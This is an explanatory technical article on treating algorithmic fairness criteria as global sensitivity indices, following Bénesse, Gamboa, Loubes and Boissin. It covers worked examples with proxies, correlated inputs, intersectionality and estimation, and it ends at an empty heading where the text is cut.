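# Fairness as Global Sensitivity Analysis: The Proposal of Bénesse, Gamboa, Loubes and Boissin

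## Fairness criteria written as sensitivity indices

Fairness as global sensitivity analysis measures how strongly a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity influences a statistical model's output or its errors. Clément Bénesse, Fabrice Gamboa, Jean-Michel Loubes and Thibaut Boissin, all working in Toulouse, proposed it in a preprint, *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), and then in an article of the same title in *Machine Learning*, published online in June 2022 and included in the journal's 2024 volume. They argue that the common definitions of fairness are special cases of the indices engineers use to rank the inputs of a computer model, so choosing a definition of fairness means choosing an index.

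Bénesse (2021), then a doctoral student under Gamboa and Loubes, gave one reason for the project in a conference abstract for specialists in sensitivity analysis: the older criteria compare two discrete groups in a classification problem, so they don't cover continuous attributes such as age or continuous outputs such as prices. Certification was another concern. In *(Deep) Machine Learning Algorithms Bias & Explainability Challenges for Regulation*, Loubes and Risser point out that analysts already use sensitivity analysis to certify computer code, for instance in nuclear safety, and present the work on fairness as a way to extend that practice to machine learning.

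### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute, written S, is a characteristic that, for legal or moral reasons, should not drive a decision. Deleting S from the data before training a model does not stop it from influencing decisions if the remaining features carry information about it. Suppose a lender removes sex from its files but keeps weekly working hours, and the women in those files work part-time more often than the men. A model that gives part-time workers lower scores will give women lower scores on average, even though sex is not one of its inputs. Working hours are then a proxy, which is a permitted feature that is correlated with the protected attribute.

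Loubes and Risser illustrate the point with the Adult dataset, a public file on 48,842 people that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing sex from the training data left the disparity between the predictions for men and for women unchanged. A model's output can still vary with S after S is removed from its inputs, so one has to measure whether it does.

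### How sensitivity analysis divides up variance

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the variation of a model's output over the whole range of inputs. The analyst treats the inputs as random variables and compares them with the outputs. The analyst does not need access to the model's code, so the method suits an auditor who has only a record of applications and decisions.

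The best-known indices are those that the mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in 1990. They rest on a decomposition of variance that requires the inputs to be independent of one another, an assumption that holds for the rest of this section unless the text notes otherwise. (Correlated inputs need two further versions of the indices.) Under independence, any output f with finite variance is the sum of a constant, one term for each single input, one term for each pair of inputs, and so on, and these terms are uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add up. With only two inputs, S and X:

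Var(f) = V_S + V_X + V_SX

Here V_S is the variance due to S alone, V_X is the variance due to X alone, and V_SX is the variance due to their interaction, which is any effect they have together beyond their separate effects.

The first-order Sobol' index of S is the share of the output's variance explained by S alone:

V_S / Var(f) = Var(E[f|S]) / Var(f)

To compute it, one takes the average output at each value of S, measures how much those averages vary, and divides by the total variance. The total Sobol' index of S is the share of the variance that involves S, alone or in interaction with others:

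(V_S + V_SX) / Var(f) = E[Var(f|X)] / Var(f)

For the total index, one holds every other input fixed, measures how much the output still varies, and averages the result. The index also equals 1 minus the share of the output's variance that all the other inputs explain together.

For example, let S and X be independent, each taking the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and let a score be f = 2X + S + SX. The three terms have variances 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6. The first-order index of S is 1/6, and its total index, which includes the interaction SX, is 2/6. For X, the first-order index is 4/6 and the total index is 5/6. The first-order indices sum to less than 1 because they omit the interaction, and the total indices sum to more than 1 because both include it.

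Auditors now compute such figures for language models. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports first-order indices for a university admissions task with no protected attribute in the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, the index was 0.41 for the applicant's grade average, 0.07 for the number of letters, 0.02 for the number of extracurricular activities and 0.01 for the university. Grades alone thus accounted for about two fifths of the variation in that model's output. For Ministral-8B, the index for grades was 0.63.

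### Four criteria and their indices

The central step is Definition 2 of the article, where Bénesse and colleagues measure unfairness by applying an index Γ to a quantity Φ computed from the features and the true outcome Y. Any Γ qualifies if Γ(Φ, S) is 0 when Φ is independent of S and 1 when Φ is a function of S. The user chooses both Φ and Γ, and the familiar fairness criteria correspond to particular combinations.

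The table follows the article, except that it writes the model as f(X, S), where X means all the features other than S. Bénesse and colleagues write f(X) and sometimes include S in X, which makes their formula for disparate treatment hard to read. *When Global Sensitivity Analysis provides insight into Group Fairness* (Bénesse, 2022) also uses f(X, S).

| Criterion | Condition for a yes/no model | Quantity before normalisation | Index |
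|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal approval rates across groups | Var(E[f∣S]) | First-order Sobol' index of f |
| Avoiding disparate treatment | Equal approval rates for people with the same X | E[Var(f∣X)] | Total Sobol' index of f |
| Equality of odds | Equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome Y | E[Var(E[f∣S,Y]∣Y)] | An independent Cramér–von Mises index, taken given Y |
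| Avoiding disparate mistreatment | Equal error rates across groups | Var(E[ℓ(f,Y)∣S]) | First-order Sobol' index of the errors |

Statistical parity and avoiding disparate mistreatment use the same sensitivity index, applied to the model's output for parity and to its loss ℓ(f,Y) for disparate mistreatment. For a yes/no model, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. Suppose the model approves half the applicants in each of two equal-sized groups but is wrong about 10% of one group and 20% of the other. The index is then 0 for the output and about 0.02 for the loss.

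A perfect predictor shows the opposite pattern. If 70% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size would repay a loan, a model that approves exactly those people satisfies equality of odds, but its parity index is about 0.04. A model can also satisfy equality of odds without having equal error rates, or have equal error rates without satisfying equality of odds. For example, a model might be wrong about 10% of each group, with all its errors in one group being refusals of people who would have repaid and all its errors in the other being loans to people who default. The index of the errors is then 0, but equality of odds fails. If a model instead approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups, equality of odds holds, but with repayment rates of 70% and 50% the model is wrong about 13% of the first group and 15% of the second.

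The first-order index matches statistical parity exactly only for a yes/no output. Statistical parity requires the whole distribution of the output to be independent of S, whereas the first-order index compares only averages. Suppose a model gives every man a score of 50 and each woman 0 or 100 by coin toss. Both averages are 50, so the first-order index is 0, even though no woman gets the same score as a man. With equal numbers of men and women, the total index is 0.5, which reveals the dependence. Definition 2 allows this because it requires the measure to be 0 under independence but does not require independence whenever the measure is 0. To certify parity in scores or prices from an index of 0, an auditor needs an index that compares whole distributions, such as the Cramér–von Mises index.

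Bénesse and colleagues also fit measures from other fairness research into their framework. One is the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, the largest possible correlation between a function of S and a function of the output. Its square is the largest first-order Sobol' index over all transformations of the output (the article's formula omits the square). For the coin-tossing model the coefficient is 1, because a score's distance from 50 perfectly separates women from men. Bénesse and colleagues still prefer Sobol' indices, partly because searching over all transformations takes a lot of computation and partly because fairness by that coefficient is harder to attain.

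### A yes/no classifier in numbers

For a binary attribute and a yes/no decision the parity index has a simple closed form. Let q be the minority's share of the population, Δ the gap between the two approval rates, and p the overall approval rate. Then

parity index = q(1−q)Δ² / p(1−p)

Bénesse and colleagues derive the numerator in an appendix, where they set the variance of the output to 1 for simplicity. They conclude that the index and the gap express the same thing up to a constant that depends on the proportions of the groups. Restoring the variance of a yes/no output, p(1−p), gives the full formula. The "constant" changes from one population to the next, so it deserves more attention than the appendix gives it.

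The figures below are worked examples and do not come from the article. The ratio in the table is the minority's approval rate divided by the majority's. It is usually called disparate impact, a term Bénesse and colleagues also use for the gap.

| Minority's share | Majority approved | Minority approved | Gap | Ratio | Parity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.67 | 0.040 |
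| 5% | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.67 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 60 points | 0 | 0.070 |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.002 |

With equal groups and approval rates of 60% and 40%, p is 0.5 and the index is 0.25 × 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.04. If the minority makes up 5% of the population, p rises to 0.59 and the index falls to 0.0475 × 0.04 / 0.2419, or about 0.008. That is a fifth of its earlier value, although the two approval rates, and therefore their gap and ratio, are unchanged. Even a model that refuses the whole 5% minority has an index of only 0.07. The last row shows a separate effect of rare approvals, which can keep the index close to 0 even when a model approves one group at half the rate of the other.

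The index correctly measures how much of the variation in decisions across the whole population is associated with S, and a small group cannot account for much of that variation. An engineer deciding which uncertain input to determine first is right to ignore one that hardly ever varies. But the size of a minority group is irrelevant to a member who wants to know whether her chances are worse.

The difference matters once someone sets a threshold. Bénesse and colleagues relax perfect fairness to approximate fairness, which requires the index to stay below a small number ε. If ε is 0.01 and the overall approval rate is 50%, the rule allows a gap of 10 percentage points between groups of equal size, but about 23 points when the minority is 5% of the population. A single threshold for all attributes and populations would therefore protect small minorities least. A regulator could avoid this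 by fixing the largest acceptable gap and calculating ε from it for each population, or by computing the index on data reweighted so that the groups count equally. Reweighting the 5% case brings the index back to 0.04.

The dependence on group size is useful in other settings. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), including Loubes, arrive at the same numerator for the variance between two groups. They want to divide a continuous attribute such as skin tone into the groups that a model treats most differently. The factor q(1−q) is largest when the groups are the same size, which they consider an advantage because it steers the search away from very small groups, whose unusual rates may be due to their size. This advantage doesn't apply to an auditor whose groups are already defined.

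### Two attributes at once

Discrimination can affect people with a particular combination of attributes, such as women of one ethnicity, without showing up when each attribute is examined separately. Kimberlé Crenshaw named this intersectionality in 1989. Bénesse and colleagues handle it by treating several protected attributes as one variable. Under their Definition 3, an output is intersectionally fair if the measure Γ(Φ; (S1, …, Sm)) equals 0.

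Their example has two independent attributes and the output S1 × S2. It works if each attribute takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. (With values of 0 and 1, each first-order index would be 1/3.) If the attributes are gender and ethnicity, and an output of +1 means approval, the model approves women of one ethnicity and men of the other, and refuses everyone else. Half of each gender and half of each ethnicity are approved, so each first-order index is 0. The two attributes together determine the decision completely, so the index for the pair is 1. This proves Proposition 2 of the article, that parity for each attribute separately does not guarantee parity for their combinations.

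Proposition 3 is less secure. Under it, avoiding disparate treatment for S1, which means a total index of 0 for S1, implies intersectional fairness for every intersection that includes S1. A model that outputs S2 is a counterexample, though not one given in the article. This model ignores S1, so the total index of S1 is 0. But the pair (S1, S2) determines the output, so by Definition 2 the index of the pair must be 1. If S1 is sex and S2 is ethnicity, the model decides on ethnicity alone, yet under Proposition 3 it would count as fair for the intersection of the two.

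| Output | First-order index of S1 | Total index of S1 | Interaction of S1 and S2 | Index of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 × S2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The trouble is that the pair's index can mean two things. The published proof relies on the total index of (S1, S2) being no larger than the total index of S1. This is true of the interaction term, V_S1S2 / Var(f), which is one of the parts that make up the total index of S1. If the pair is treated as a single variable, the inequality is reversed, because adding an attribute to a set never reduces the variance that the set explains. Bénesse and colleagues evidently had the interaction in mind, since they give the output S1 in the same proof as a case where the pair's index is 0, and remark elsewhere that intersectional fairness concerns only the influence due to interactions. Proposition 3 therefore holds for the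 interaction term but not for the joint influence that Definition 3 describes.

Definition 3 as written seems the better of the two readings for an audit. For a yes/no model, a joint first-order index of 0 means equal approval rates in every subgroup, which includes parity for each attribute separately. Proposition 3 also becomes true under Definition 3 if one strengthens its premise to require a total index of 0 for every attribute in the intersection, because the output then varies with none of them and the joint index is 0 too.

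The effect of group size is stronger for intersections, because they are smaller than the groups that form them. If two independent attributes each apply to 10% of people, both apply to 1%. If a model refuses everyone in that intersection and approves 60% of everyone else, the joint index is about 0.015.

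## A model with correlated inputs, worked through

The variance decomposition requires independent inputs, but a feature can be a proxy only if it is correlated with the protected attribute. The indices therefore need revising in the cases that matter most for fairness. A small model from the experiments in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* shows how. It has one protected attribute S and one permitted feature X, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. S is continuous, like age.

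Let the score be f = 0.7X + 0.3S. Its variance has three parts:

Var(f) = 0.7² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.79

If X and S were independent, the variance would consist only of their separate contributions, 0.49 and 0.09. The remaining 0.21 comes from the correlation, and the formula doesn't assign it to either input. The first-order indices, 0.91 for X and 0.53 for S, sum to about 1.45 because both count the variation that the inputs share. The formula used so far for the total index of S, E[Var(f|X)] / Var(f), gives only 0.09, which is less than the first-order index of 0.53. This can't happen with independent inputs, so under correlation the formula no longer measures the total influence of S.

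### Four indices in place of two

Mara and Tarantola proposed a remedy in *Variance-based sensitivity indices for models with dependent inputs* (2012), which they wrote for engineers who want to simplify their models. With Annoni, in *Non-parametric methods for global sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs* (2015), they applied the approach to a computer model of radioactive substances migrating underground. The idea is to replace the correlated inputs with independent ones and then use the ordinary decomposition. In the Gaussian model there are two ways to do this:

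- Write X = 0.5S + R, where R is the part of X that is independent of S. S then keeps everything the two inputs share.
- Write S = 0.5X + T, where T is the part of S that is independent of X. X then keeps everything they share.

R and T each have variance 0.75. S is independent of R, and X is independent of T, so each rewriting gives S ordinary first-order and total indices.

| Index of S | Formula | Includes what S shares with X | Includes joint influence |
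|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Var(E[f∣S]) / Var(f) | Yes | No |
| Total | 1 − Var(E[f∣R]) / Var(f) | Yes | Yes |
| Independent first-order | Var(E[f∣T]) / Var(f) | No | No |
| Independent total | E[Var(f∣X)] / Var(f) | No | Yes |

Subtraction is enough to find R when the inputs are Gaussian. For other distributions, Bénesse and colleagues use the Rosenblatt transform, which replaces each value of X with its rank among people who have the same S. For example, it replaces a woman's working hours with her percentile among women.

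The journal article misprints the total index. Its equation 7 gives the index as E[Var(f|Z)] / Var(f), where Z, called T here, is the part of S that the other features do not predict. This formula holds T fixed and lets everything else vary, so it measures the influence of everything except T. For f = 2X it gives S an index of 1, the largest possible value, whereas the article's table of results has 0.25. An appendix gives a correct version, which agrees with the formula above.

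Bénesse and colleagues use the four indices to tell apart three ways in which an input can affect an output:

- Direct influence. If f = X + S, and the inputs are independent with equal variances, all four indices of S are 0.5.
- Influence through another feature, which they call a "bouncing" effect. If X is partly determined by S and the model outputs X, the first-order and total indices of S are positive, but both independent indices are 0.
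- Joint influence. If f = S × X, and the inputs are independent with mean 0, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1.

Bénesse et al. interpret a large gap between a first-order index and the matching total index as a sign of joint influence, and a large gap between an index and its independent version as a sign of influence through other features.

### The Gaussian experiment

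The experiment covers three cases: f = 2X with a correlation of 0.5, f = 0.7X + 0.3S with the same correlation, and f = 0.7X + 0.3S with uncorrelated inputs. The indices for the second case take only a few lines to derive by hand. Substituting X = 0.5S + R gives

f = 0.7(0.5S + R) + 0.3S = 0.65S + 0.7R

The variance due to S is 0.65² = 0.4225 and the variance due to R is 0.49 × 0.75 = 0.3675, which together make 0.79. There is no interaction, so the first-order and total indices of S are both 0.4225 / 0.79, or about 0.53. Substituting S = 0.5X + T instead gives

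f = 0.7X + 0.3(0.5X + T) = 0.85X + 0.3T

Now only the T term is attributed to S. Its variance is 0.09 × 0.75 = 0.0675, so both independent indices are 0.0675 / 0.79, or about 0.09.

Because Bénesse and colleagues know the joint distribution of the inputs, they can simulate as many cases as they need. The table gives the estimates from their preprint, with the theoretical values they report in brackets.

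| Output and correlation | Input | First-order | Total | Independent first-order | Independent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X, correlation 0.5 | X | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.75 (0.75) |
| | S | 0.24 (0.25) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| 0.7X + 0.3S, correlation 0.5 | X | 0.91 (0.91) | 0.92 (0.91) | 0.51 (0.48) | 0.52 (0.47) |
| | S | 0.52 (0.53) | 0.54 (0.53) | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.09 (0.09) |
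| 0.7X + 0.3S, correlation 0 | X | 0.78 (0.84) | 0.84 (0.84) | 0.81 (0.84) | 0.82 (0.84) |
| | S | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.16) | 0.14 (0.16) | 0.15 (0.16) |

Every theoretical value lies inside the reported 95% confidence interval. The 0.48 should be 0.47, because the two independent indices of X are equal in a model without interactions. When the inputs are uncorrelated, R is X and T is S, so the four indices all equal 0.09 / 0.58, or about 0.16.

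The model f = 2X does not use S, but S still accounts for a quarter of the variance of the score. All of this influence comes through X as a proxy for S, so the independent indices for S are correctly 0.

The second case is harder to interpret. Bénesse and colleagues say that the difference between the first-order index of S and its independent version, here about 0.45, quantifies the influence that S has through X. A calculation they do not make shows that this difference appears to overstate that influence. If S really does influence X, so that X = 0.5S + R describes a cause and its effect, then S moves the score by 0.35S through X and by 0.3S directly. The effect through X has variance 0.35² = 0.1225, which is only 0.155 of the total, so the gap is nearly three times as large as the influence through X alone. Most of the rest of the gap, 0.266, arises because the two effects have the same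 sign, so their covariance adds to the variance. The last 0.028 is direct influence, which the independent index omits because it discards the part of S that X predicts.

### Disparate treatment

Bénesse, Gamboa, Loubes and Boissin use E[Var(f|X)] as their formula for avoiding disparate treatment and call it the total Sobol' index. That label is correct when S and X are independent, but when they are correlated, E[Var(f|X)] is the numerator of the independent total index (equation 9 of the article).

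The mislabelling matters because Bénesse and colleagues conclude from it that this criterion detects any influence the protected attribute can have. Their first experiment contradicts this. For f = 2X, E[Var(f|X)] is 0, so the model passes, although S accounts for a quarter of the variance. A lender that scores people only by working hours would also pass, no matter how much the average scores of men and women differed.

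The formula itself is a sensible measure of disparate treatment, which concerns people who are alike in everything except S. Only the label needs to change. Replacing the formula with the true total index would not rescue the claim about every influence either, because that index has a blind spot of its own. Consider the score f = 0.7X − 0.35S, which is not in the article, again with a correlation of 0.5. Substituting X = 0.5S + R gives

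f = 0.35S + 0.7R − 0.35S = 0.7R

S cancels out, so the score is independent of S and the first-order and total indices are both 0. But among people with the same X, those with a higher S get a lower score. The variance of f is 0.3675 and the variance of the T term is 0.35² × 0.75, or about 0.092, so both independent indices are 0.25. A model like this fully satisfies statistical parity, but it does so through disparate treatment, because it subtracts from each person's score exactly the average advantage of people with the same S.

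This example also refutes Remark 2 of the article, which states that the independent first-order index never exceeds the first-order index and that the independent total index never exceeds the total index. Here both independent indices are 0.25, while the first-order and total indices are both 0. A first-order index is still never larger than the total index from the same rewriting, because each rewriting uses independent inputs. Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, notes a similar failure for Shapley effects, which are another way of dividing variance among inputs. Shapley effects lie between the Sobol' indices when the inputs are independent, but this relationship fails when the inputs are dependent.

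### From indices to causes

Bénesse and colleagues then interpret the indices causally. They describe a decision process with a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In their graphs, S can influence the output by a direct arrow, by a path through X, or by both. In Proposition 1, they claim that a total index of 0 means that no path of any kind connects S to the output, and that an independent total index of 0 means that there is no direct arrow. If both claims were true, an auditor could rule out causal influence without knowing the graph.

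They illustrate the difference with college admissions. Men and women apply to different departments at different rates, and some departments are more competitive than others. Gender can then affect admission through the choice of department even if no admissions officer considers it. They call this fair, but would call admissions unfair if there were a direct arrow from gender to the decision. By that standard, f = 2X is fair even though its first-order index is 0.25.

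Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply. Department A admits 60% of applicants of each gender and department B admits 20%, and 80% of the men but only 40% of the women apply to A. Overall, 52% of men and 36% of women get in, which gives a first-order index of about 0.026. If test scores determine admission within each department, and X records both department and score, the independent total index is 0, consistent with Proposition 1. But an auditor without the scores, who conditions only on department, gets 0.84, because E[Var(f|X)] then includes all the variation that the scores cause. To avoid this, the auditor can use E[Var(E[f|S, X]|X)], which compares the admission rates of men and women within each department and is 0 here.

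The claim about a total index of 0 fails for the score 0.7X − 0.35S. If S influences X, then S has both a path to the score through X and a direct arrow to it, yet the total index is 0 because the two effects cancel. The article's proof shows that the output can be written without a term for S, but wrongly assumes that this means there is no path from S to the output.

If the total index is 0, the output is a function of R alone, so its whole distribution is the same at every value of S. This is full statistical parity, which a first-order index of 0 does not guarantee for scores or prices. Full parity does not imply a total index of 0, however. If S is +1 or −1 and X is an independent normal variable with mean 0, the output S × X has the same distribution for both groups but a total index of 1. A total index of 0 rules out causal paths only if we also assume that no effects cancel exactly,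 which is known in causal inference as faithfulness. A developer who adjusts a model to achieve parity creates such cancellation deliberately, even though it may be unlikely in nature.

With several permitted features, even the value of the total index can depend on the order in which we remove S from them. Suppose S is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X1 and X2 are standard normal variables with correlation 0.5 when S is +1 and −0.5 when S is −1. The output f = X1 is independent of S, but its total index for S is 0 if we start with X1 and 0.25 if we start with X2. Bénesse and colleagues treat the order as if it does not matter, which is correct for jointly Gaussian inputs but not in general.

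The claim about the independent total index fails when there is a perfect proxy. Suppose X includes a form of address that every woman and no man uses. Sex is then a function of X, so E[Var(f|X)] is 0 for any model, including one that uses only sex. A strong proxy gives nearly the same result. If S and X are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.99 and the model outputs S, the independent total index is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02.

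An independent total index of 0 shows that, for the population in the data, one could reproduce the model's outputs from X without S. It rules out a direct arrow only if each value of X occurs with each value of S, so that the data contain people who differ in S alone. Correlated Gaussian inputs meet this condition as long as the correlation is below 1, but the example with a correlation of 0.99 shows that a small positive index gives an auditor little reassurance.

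### Later decompositions for dependent inputs

Gamboa and Loubes returned to the underlying problem with three co-authors in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023). They decompose the output directly, without first replacing the inputs with independent ones. They prove that any output with finite variance has a unique decomposition into a constant, a term for each input and a term for each combination of inputs, if the inputs meet two conditions. The first is that no group of inputs can be a function of another, which excludes perfect proxies. The second limits how strong the remaining dependence can be. With two inputs, the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient between them must be below 1.

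These conditions are much weaker than earlier ones. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011), required the joint density of the inputs to stay above a fixed fraction of the product of their separate densities. Correlated normal variables violate this, so their result does not cover even the small model used here.

In the newer decomposition, the term for a pair is uncorrelated with the terms for its members, but the terms for S and X may be correlated with each other. For f = 0.7X + 0.3S, the terms are simply 0.7X and 0.3S. Il Idrissi and colleagues define several quantities from such terms, three of which bear on fairness:

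- The structural contribution of S is the variance of its own term.
- The correlative contribution of S is the covariance of its term with the others, and it can be negative.
- The dependence effect of S is the variance of the difference between its own term and the best prediction of the output from S alone.

The table applies these definitions to the three scores with a correlation of 0.5 and gives all values as shares of Var(f). The calculations are not in either paper.

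| Output | First-order index of S | Independent total index of S | Structural contribution | Correlative contribution | Dependence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7X + 0.3S | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.7X − 0.35S | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

For 0.7X + 0.3S, the dependence effect is 0.155 before rounding, which equals the influence of S through X. The gap between the older indices overstated this influence. For 0.7X − 0.35S, the structural contribution and the dependence effect show that S acts by both routes, and the negative correlative contribution shows that the two routes offset each other. Strong proxies also distort the results less. When the correlation is 0.99 and the model outputs S, the structural contribution is 1, whereas the independent total index is 0.02.

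An auditor would still need to choose among these quantities. For 2X, the structural and correlative contributions are both 0, so an auditor who looked only at those two would miss the proxy. The decomposition also does not show why X and S are correlated, since X could influence S or something else could influence both.

It is also hard to compute. Il Idrissi and colleagues name estimation as the first main challenge to using their indices. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls the computation a difficult and open problem for dependent inputs. It does, however, use TreeHFD, a recent algorithm by Bénard that estimates the decomposition from a data sample with ensembles of decision trees.

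## Estimating the indices on income and recidivism data

The inputs of the Gaussian model had a known distribution, so its indices could be calculated exactly. An auditor has only a finite sample of people and decisions, and another sample from the same population would give a different estimate. Uncertainty quantification, the field that studies how uncertainty about a model's inputs affects its output, has standard tools for this problem. In *When Global Sensitivity Analysis provides insights into Group Fairness*, Bénesse (2022) argues that lawmakers also need these tools, since the European Commission's draft documents on AI refer to "preliminary defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

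For a yes/no decision and a binary attribute, an auditor can test parity with Pearson's chi-squared test of independence. The test statistic for the two-by-two table of groups and decisions equals the parity index multiplied by the number of people in the record. The auditor can reject parity at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84, which with 1,000 people means an index above about 0.004. Even under perfect parity the statistic averages about 1, so an index computed from 100 people averages about 0.01.

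An auditor can certify approximate fairness only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Failing to reject parity is not enough, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. Anterior, a company that automates prior authorization (an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it), set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for differences in error rates. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the estimated differences for sex, age and socioeconomic status fall within that tolerance, but the intervals for race are wider because some groups had few members.

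### Pairs that share one input

For scores and continuous attributes, *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* gives a Monte Carlo method, which estimates the index from simulated people. The first-order index of S takes four steps:

1. Draw a person with attribute S and features X, and compute the output.
2. Keep S, draw new features from the distribution of X among people with that S, and compute the output again.
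3. Repeat this many times and average the product of the two outputs.
4. Subtract the average product for unrelated people, then divide by the variance of the output.

Once S is fixed, the two outputs are independent, so any covariance between them across the population comes from S. This covariance is the numerator of the index, and in the Gaussian model, where f = 0.65S + 0.7R, it equals 0.65² = 0.4225. The total index uses pairs of outputs that share R but not S, and its numerator is half the average squared difference between paired outputs.

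Theorem 1 of the article states that such estimates converge to the true index, and that the error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². A 95% confidence interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, and halving its width takes four times as many simulations. The proof relies on the estimate being a smooth function of four sample averages. These averages are jointly normal in large samples, and the delta method, a standard result, extends this to the estimate. Bénesse and colleagues believe they were the first to prove such a theorem for the indices with correlated inputs. Their variance formulas hold only for an output with mean 0, so a user needs to subtract the output's average first.

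Step 2 requires knowing the joint distribution of S and X and running the model on invented people, and an auditor with only a record of decisions can do neither. If S is binary, the auditor can instead pair two recorded men or two recorded women, which is enough to estimate the first-order index. The independent total index is harder to estimate because it requires people with the same X and different S, and exact matches are rare when the data has many features.

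If a company refuses access to its model, an auditor can train a surrogate model that approximates it and compute the indices for the surrogate. Bénesse's bound on the resulting error in a Sobol' index, the mean squared difference between the two models divided by Var(f), is too small. For example, let S and X be independent with variance 1. The model S + X has an index of 0.5 for S, and the surrogate 1.1S + X has an index of 1.21/2.21, or about 0.548. The bound is 0.01/2 = 0.005, but the actual error is about 0.048. The geometric proof on Bénesse's slides supports a weaker bound, the square root of that ratio, which is about 0.07 here. Under the weaker bound, a surrogate whose squared error is 1% of the variance could give an index that is wrong by up to 0.1, whereas the stated bound would limit the error to 0.01.

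### When the population is uncertain

An auditor may not know how common the protected attribute is, perhaps because nobody recorded it. The parity index then has a range of possible values, because it depends on the size of the minority. Second-level global sensitivity analysis treats the distribution of an input as uncertain. The analyst computes the ordinary indices under each plausible distribution and measures how much they depend on that distribution.

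*New statistical methodology for second level global sensitivity analysis* (2019), by Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent, analyzes a model with three inputs and 27 possible combinations of their distributions. For each combination, they simulated 1,000 cases and computed how strongly the output depended on each input. The second-level indices were 0.42 for the first input's distribution, 0.25 for the second's and 0.009 for the third's, so an analyst could safely fix the third distribution and focus on learning the other two. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022) applies the method to a simulated accident in a sodium-cooled nuclear reactor. To save computation, it uses a single sample from a reference distribution instead of a new sample for each candidate distribution.

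Bénesse and colleagues suggested using this for fairness when the distribution of the protected attribute is unknown, but left the work to future papers. Bénesse took it up in 2022 with two estimators for second-level Sobol' indices, one based on pairs that share an input and one based on ranks. The aim is to check whether an algorithm remains fair when applied to a different population. Neither the abstract nor the slides include a numerical fairness example, and the slides mention only "hints" for certification.

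To certify a model, a regulator would need the largest parity index across the plausible populations. A second-level index would not be enough. Suppose the parity index lies between 0.001 and 0.002 for every plausible population, and the size of the minority is the only unknown. The second-level index for that size is then 1, the maximum, although the model is close to parity in every case.

Other papers address similar questions with different methods. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a system and its environment over time, treats unknown facts about the environment as parameters, and uses sensitivity analysis to find which of them most affect long-term fairness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a tool in which the user sets the probability that a recorded outcome is wrong, or that a person is missing from the sample. The tool then uses optimisation to calculate the effect on a fairness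 measure. *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* (2023) covers training a fair model when the protected attribute is missing or wrong for some people.

An auditor can also represent a different population by reweighting the existing data. In *Global explanation of machine learning with sensitivity analysis*, Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2020) change the weights until a feature's average reaches a chosen value, while keeping the overall distribution as close as possible to the original. They then recompute the model's average prediction and error rate, which requires no new predictions.

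### Comparing whole distributions

In the earlier coin-toss example, where every man scores 50 and each woman scores 0 or 100, the first-order Sobol' index misses the difference between the groups because it compares only averages. The Cramér–von Mises index detects the difference by turning the score into a series of yes/no questions. For each threshold t, it takes the first-order Sobol' index of the answer to "is the score at most t?" and then averages over thresholds drawn from the scores themselves. The average gives more weight to thresholds that divide the population evenly:

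Cramér–von Mises index = ∫ Var(P(f ≤ t | S)) dF(t) / ∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dF(t)

F(t) is the share of the population with a score of at most t. In the coin-toss example, half the women and none of the men score at most 0, while half the women and all the men score at most 50. At both thresholds, group explains a third of the variance in whether a person scores at most that threshold, so the index is 1/3.

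If the output is 0 or 1, the Cramér–von Mises index depends only on whether the output equals 0. That indicator is the decision with its labels reversed, so the Cramér–von Mises and Sobol' indices are equal. Computing the Cramér–von Mises index as well therefore adds no information to an audit of final decisions.

Maximal correlation, the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, is stricter than the Cramér–von Mises index. It is taken over every transformation of the score, so its square can't be smaller than the index, which is an average over thresholds. Both are 0 only under independence.

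Bénesse and colleagues also define an independent Cramér–von Mises index, which removes what the other features predict. Their Definition 1 averages E[Var(1{f ≤ t}|X)] over the thresholds t, where 1{f ≤ t} is 1 if the score is at most t and 0 otherwise. As in the admissions example with missing test scores, this formula attributes to S variation caused by anything absent from the data. In their appendix, they estimate a better quantity, based on E[Var(P(f ≤ t | S, X)|X)], which measures only the variation that S explains beyond X.

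### Estimates from a single sample

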